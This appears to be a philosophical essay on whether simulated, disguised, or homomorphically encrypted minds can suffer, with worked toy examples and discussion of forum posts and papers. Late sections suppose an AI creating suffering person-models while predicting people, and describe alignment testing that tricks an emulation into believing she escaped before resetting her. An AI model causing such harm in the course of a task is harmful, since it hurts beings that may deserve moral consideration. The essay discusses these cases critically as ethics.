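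Sandberg's 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* offers a rule for people who can't settle that question. His "principle of assuming the most" is that we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. A researcher who would give a mouse a painkiller before operating on it should therefore do the equivalent for an emulated mouse.

The rule is plausible because an emulation has so much in common with the original. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's definition of an emulation as having "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". A saved copy of the mouse lacks that structure, because no part of the file affects any other part until a computer loads it. If the rule also covered files, a laboratory that saved the mouse's state a thousand times a second would be responsible for the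 welfare of 3.6 million mice after an hour.

None of this relies on the idea that written numbers can suffer, so the technician can reject that idea without giving up any reason to care about simulated people.

### If printing is harmless, is running harmless too?

Someone could still use Denicola's steps to argue that she has nothing to worry about:

1. Printing a finished record of a pain hurts nobody.
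2. A series of tiny changes leads from printing the record to running the simulation.
3. No tiny change turns a harmless act into a harmful one.
4. So running the simulation hurts nobody.

The same reasoning would prove that boiling water is safe. Bathwater at 20 degrees doesn't scald anyone, and warming harmless water by a hundredth of a degree never seems to make it scald. The conclusion is false, so the third premise can't be trusted in general. There may be a sharp line that we can't find, a range of unclear cases, or a harm that grows gradually.

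The argument also works in reverse. Someone who assumes that running the simulation hurts somebody can use the same tiny changes to conclude that printing the number does too. At most, the changes show that the two acts are alike, and we need another reason to decide whether both are harmful or neither is.

We know from experience what happens at both extremes of bathwater temperature, but nobody has observed whether a simulation feels pain. Someone who doubts that it does may have good reasons, such as Searle's or the biological ones, but then those reasons support her conclusion and the series of small changes adds no further support.

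At each step, the computer randomly either calculates the next brain state or loads a saved one. Each loaded state breaks the chain of cause and effect. Ten minutes contain 600,000 states, so we can work out how long the unbroken stretches would be.

| Share of states calculated | Average unbroken stretch | Longest stretch we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 seconds | About 0.02 seconds |
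| 99% | 0.1 seconds | About 0.9 seconds |
| 99.99% | 10 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If a pain needs at least a second of unbroken cause and effect, the first mixture almost certainly contains no pain, the second probably contains none, and the third contains plenty. If separate steps are enough, the amount of pain might rise with the share of calculated states. We don't know which view is right, but on both, the two ends of the series differ even though no single change matters much.

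### A person hidden among rocks

A computer can also run a simulation in a form that nobody would recognise. The forum post *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent* describes someone who wants to predict how you would react to various things he might do, including torturing you for an hour, which he is very unlikely to choose. He takes a snapshot of you and your surroundings, adds the torture, simulates the next hour and keeps only a score for the result. Many people who think simulations can feel pain would say he had tortured somebody.

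He then tries another method, adding a snapshot of some rocks to the snapshot of you, number by number. The sum doesn't describe anything that could exist. He simulates an hour for the sum and, separately, an hour for the rocks. When he subtracts the second result from the first, he gets the same score as before, apparently without ever simulating you.

The trick works for the three-cell machine if we use exclusive-or for both adding and subtracting. Here 101 is the person and 001 is the rocks.

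| Moment | Person | Rocks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 001 | 100 |
| 2 | 011 | 010 | 001 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 010 |

The computer applies "rotate left" only to the last two columns, and none of the person's states ever appears in either column. But combining them at any moment gives her state at that moment.

This depends on the rule being *linear*, meaning that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. "Rotate left" is linear, but the rule for a neuron usually isn't. Two signals may each be too weak to make a neuron fire, yet make it fire when they arrive together. One commenter similarly objected that if you simulated a house with a bomb in it, removing the pieces of the bomb after an hour wouldn't leave the house as it would have been without one.

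The post's author answered that quantum physics is linear in the required way. Other commenters agreed, but said that the sum would contain both simulations, running side by side without affecting each other. One compared them to separate branches in the many-worlds interpretation. Another noted that anyone could subtract the rocks at any point in the hour and find the person, so the disguised version was just as bad as the plain one.

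The toy machine supports these commenters' view. If we flip the middle cell of the first sum, changing 100 to 110, the person's next state becomes 111, as it would if we flipped her own middle cell. Each of her cells corresponds to a pair of cells, one in the rocks and one in the sum, and the pairs affect one another as her cells would. The disguised simulation therefore meets Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Anyone who thinks the plain simulation hurts her because its states cause one another should think the disguised one does too.

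Another commenter noticed that a score based on the state of the world after the hour would miss the torture itself, since the victim might have recovered and forgotten it. To count the torture, the predictor needs to know what happened during the hour, which is the part he was trying to avoid simulating.

As a last defence, the author imagined a dial that gradually changes a simulation that obviously isn't conscious, such as one full of a regular checked pattern, into the simulation of torture. The author asked where on the dial consciousness appears. A commenter called hairyfigment answered that consciousness comes in degrees, as people can tell when they fall asleep, and that we don't need to understand every setting of the dial to object to the torture at one end.

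This persuaded the author, who withdrew the argument and marked the post "solved, invalid". The author now thought that a calculation's moral weight depends on how much information about the torture it contains, and that diluting the information could reduce the weight. hairyfigment's reply doesn't require this view. A person who is half asleep may feel less pain, but adding rocks to the calculation doesn't make the victim sleepy or remove any information about her.

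### Skipping the time in between

The predictor's computer still had to work through the whole hour. In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a djinn finds a way to avoid this. It wants its human victim to suffer again and again, and it believes a simulation of him would suffer as he would. Because it doesn't understand what his brain computes, it simulates the matter in his brain, one small time step at a time.

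The djinn starts with classical physics, then switches to quantum mechanics in case classical physics leaves something out. At first it keeps only one branch of the quantum state, but it has no good rule for when to trim the others, so it decides to keep them all. The state is now a list of numbers so long that its length alone would take about 1.6 × 10²⁹ digits to write down.

The djinn then thinks of a shortcut, which we can illustrate with two cells that swap their contents at every tick. Their sum never changes, and their difference switches sign each time. If the cells start at 1 and 0, their sum and difference are both 1. After a million and one ticks, the sum is still 1 and the difference is −1, so the cells must hold 0 and 1. We got the answer without working through the ticks because the sum and the difference each change in a very simple way, independently of each other.

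Finding combinations like these is called *diagonalisation*. The djinn rewrites the victim's quantum state as a sum of states with definite energies, each multiplied by a complex number. We can picture each complex number as an arrow that turns at a steady rate. To find the victim's state at any later time, the djinn turns each arrow by the right amount and adds the multiplied states together.

Now the djinn doesn't know how many moments it has to calculate for him to suffer. If it calculates a tenth of them, does he suffer a tenth as much? Is one moment enough, if in that moment he remembers suffering? Perhaps the pain began when the djinn finished the diagonalisation, or one step earlier. But diagonalising only redescribes the problem, as a change of coordinates does, so perhaps the pain began when the djinn chose the starting state and the rule. The djinn had calculated nothing at that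 point, and it can't see how mathematics that nobody has computed could suffer.

If experience requires states that cause one another, the suffering must have ended by the time the simulation was diagonalised. In the classical simulation, the numbers for one neuron affected the numbers for the next. After the diagonalisation, each arrow turns independently of the others, and the moments the djinn works out don't affect one another either. It is harder to say whether the suffering survived in the first quantum version, because its numbers describe possible arrangements of the whole man, not separate parts of him.

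A physicist could describe a living brain with the same turning arrows, and its neurons would still be connected. But in the djinn's calculation, nothing corresponds to the neurons until the djinn adds up the arrows.

No real computer could diagonalise a person. Egan also doubts that Hashlife, the method that jumps ahead in simple grid worlds, could efficiently do anything similar for a human body. So anyone who wants to know what a simulated person will do next will probably have to run the simulation.

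### Minds that run under encryption

A more practical disguise is *homomorphic encryption*, which lets people compute on data without decrypting it. As ACM Queue explains, this lets someone process data without having access to it. For example, a hospital could pay a company to analyse its records without letting the company read them.

In a simplified version of one encryption method, the key is an odd number, such as 101. To decrypt a number, you divide it by 101 and look at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0.

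| | Encrypted number | Remainder | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 306 | 3 | 1 |
| Second digit | 507 | 2 | 0 |
| The two added | 813 | 5 | 1 |
| The two multiplied | 155,142 | 6 | 0 |

Adding the encrypted numbers works like an exclusive-or gate, and multiplying them works like an AND gate. The water computer needed these two gates to compute anything, and whoever does the arithmetic never needs the key. However, the remainders grow at every step, and once they pass 101 the answers go wrong. The computer scientist Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 by finding a way to reduce the build-up without revealing the data. Secure methods are much more complicated than this one.

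A 2017 mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, applies the idea to a brain scan. The scan's owner encrypts it and gives it to someone else, who computes a year of the encrypted simulation and sends back the result. The decrypted file contains the state of a brain that has lived through that year. The person who did the computing would not know if the year had been agony.

In a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a version by his former student Andy Drucker in which the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling gibberish. The question is whether it is producing your experience.

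Jessica Taylor argues in the 2025 forum post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that a simulated mind is probably still conscious when its computation is encrypted. She assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious. She then imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers and decrypts only the finished work, hoping that nobody will have the experience of doing it. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. Taylor finds it hard to believe that a layer of encryption would remove the experience when the key is readily available.

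Next she moves the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the computer, then destroys it. She doesn't see how events a light year away could end the experience, especially since somebody might later guess the key. This series of small steps is more convincing than the one from printing to running, because the key never affects the computation, while the steps from printing to running change what the computer does.

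As with John Smith's disk, losing a short key also leaves the description of the mind in the encrypted data.

Taylor also draws a more surprising conclusion, that either minds go beyond reality or reality goes beyond physics. The reasoning is that the encrypted person would know she was in pain, but someone who knew every physical fact about the computer couldn't work this out in any reasonable time. One commenter saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should let you quickly work out its contents. The commenter seems right, since the digits of a huge number determine its prime factors even if nobody could ever find them.

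Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* reports a related example from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read some encrypted emails but doesn't have the decryption key. Since anyone can encrypt new data, she uploads her brain, encrypts the upload in the same way, and lets the encrypted copy read the emails. If the upload is conscious, it knows what the emails say, but it can't tell anyone outside. For the same reason, an encrypted person in agony couldn't call for help, and an inspector who searched the computer for signs of pain would find only random-looking numbers.

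In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach start by assuming that a program that behaves like a person has the same experiences as that person. They construct encrypted data that can be read in two ways. With one key, it shows someone asking for the simulated person's name, and with another, it shows a cat playing with yarn. A computer runs the encrypted program once. Decrypting the result with the first key gives the person's answer to the question, and decrypting it with the second gives their response to the cat. The two experiences would be very different, but the computer performed only one computation, so Wegloop and Vach conclude that the assumption is false.

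The number 11, for example, leaves 1 when divided by 5, so it means 1 under the key 5. It leaves 4 when divided by 7, so it means 0 under the key 7. Replacing 11 with 25 changes the first meaning but not the second, because 25 means 0 under both keys. Each encrypted number therefore carries two digits, and arithmetic on it calculates with both. That looks like one machine running two simulations, as the predictor's machine did when it added a person to some rocks, so there could be two experiences without contradiction.

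Wegloop and Vach consider this reply and object that if a computation produces every experience it can be interpreted as simulating, ordinary physical processes will produce huge numbers of experiences. But someone who accepts Chalmers's restrictions doesn't have to allow every interpretation. Wegloop and Vach accept that a physical copy of a brain might have the same experiences as the original.

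In his 2014 talk, Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must keep amplifying tiny physical fluctuations into records that nothing can undo. This condition would exclude encrypted minds. He doesn't claim to know it is true, and likes it mainly because it would solve so many puzzles at once. But it wouldn't separate encrypted simulations from unencrypted ones, because an ordinary digital computer keeps such fluctuations out of its calculations either way.

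### Predicting people without creating them

The characters in *Permutation City* let intelligent life evolve in a simulated world called the Autoverse. Egan says his biggest regret about the novel is treating this idea uncritically. Getting from microbes to intelligent creatures would involve billions of sentient beings struggling and dying, and he now thinks that anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt". He says we have no right to inflict this on others just because our own ancestors went through it. He also worries that people might try to evolve artificial intelligence by breeding, testing and killing millions of sentient programs.

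The creators of the Autoverse know that they are making creatures, but somebody who only wants a prediction might cause suffering without meaning to create anyone. Some writers call this a *computation hazard*, a harm that comes from the computation itself and not from how people use the result. Yudkowsky worries that an AI trying to predict people would look for the most accurate models it could find, and that the best model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. Similarly, astronomers predicted the planets better once their models followed the planets' actual movements. An AI might test trillions of models of people and discard nearly all of them.

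People predict one another all the time without this danger. A commenter on the rocks post said he could correctly imagine how you would feel under torture without doing anything terrible. Another replied that what he imagined was far too abstract to matter much. Yudkowsky doesn't think we can count on an AI's predictions being as harmless, because its model of a person might leave out many details and still contain parts that affect one another in a way that feels like something.

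In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky (2015) suggests a safeguard that doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. Before anyone ran a program, a test would examine it and return either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". The test could return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, as long as it never returned "Definitely not a person" for a person. An AI could then use only the models that passed.

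A test that passed only programs with less than a hundred bits of memory would probably be safe, but it would pass the three-cell machine and almost nothing useful. Yudkowsky admits that he has no test that isn't trivial. The disguised simulations show one reason why a better test is difficult to design. A test that checked for simulated neurons and passed any program without them would pass both the rocks and the encrypted workers. A safe test would pass a program only if there was a positive reason to think that nobody was there, and for a large encrypted program it would nearly always have to return "Don't know".

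One commenter suggested that the AI could reason about the mathematical properties of a forbidden model without running it. If experience requires running the model, this is a real alternative, because you can prove that a program will stop without going through the program's steps yourself. But reasoning that followed the model closely enough might amount to running it, so the commenter thought the AI should test its reasoning as well.

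### Saving, reusing and deleting

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of brains. To make sure she shares human values, the company places her in fake situations and sometimes tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also resets her to an earlier state when she gets tired, and makes short-lived copies of her that each solve part of a problem. One stage of the testing takes less than two years but lasts about ten million years for Emma.

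Bradley and Saad argue that it would be seriously wrong to treat anyone who deserves moral consideration this way. They think companies could easily treat advanced successors of today's language models in similar ways. They also think developers should delay any such system that would deserve moral consideration until they can avoid these wrongs. Someone who thinks that ink feels nothing has no reason to disagree, except perhaps about Emma's saved states, because almost everything else that happens to her happens while she is running.

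Resetting Emma doesn't undo anything she felt. If the company saves her at nine o'clock, tests how she copes with a bereavement, and resets her at noon, she forgets the grief and loses three hours of her life. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls such a loss a partial death and says it doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary death. His view is easier to accept for a copy that ran for ten minutes than for one that ran for a year and made plans.

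The company might also want to use the result of the bereavement test more than once. Computers often store results in a *cache* so that they can look them up instead of computing them again. If experience requires states that cause one another, running the test again would make Emma grieve again, but looking up the result would hurt nobody. On the formal-content view, a complete record of her brain during the test could be another case of grief, but a note that she passed couldn't be. People who hold either view can therefore agree that the company should run the test once, keep the note and not record every state.

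They would disagree about copies inside the computer itself. Processors constantly copy small pieces of data from main memory into faster memory nearby, so parts of Emma's state exist in several places at once while she runs. Running her once might cause more than one pain if form is enough and every copy counts, but if causes matter, the copies are just parts of a single process.

People who think that a snapshot feels nothing may still have a reason to keep Emma's last saved state, as with the agony file. The predictor who kept only a score had the same choice. He deleted the simulated victim after an hour of torture, when he could have saved her and let her recover.
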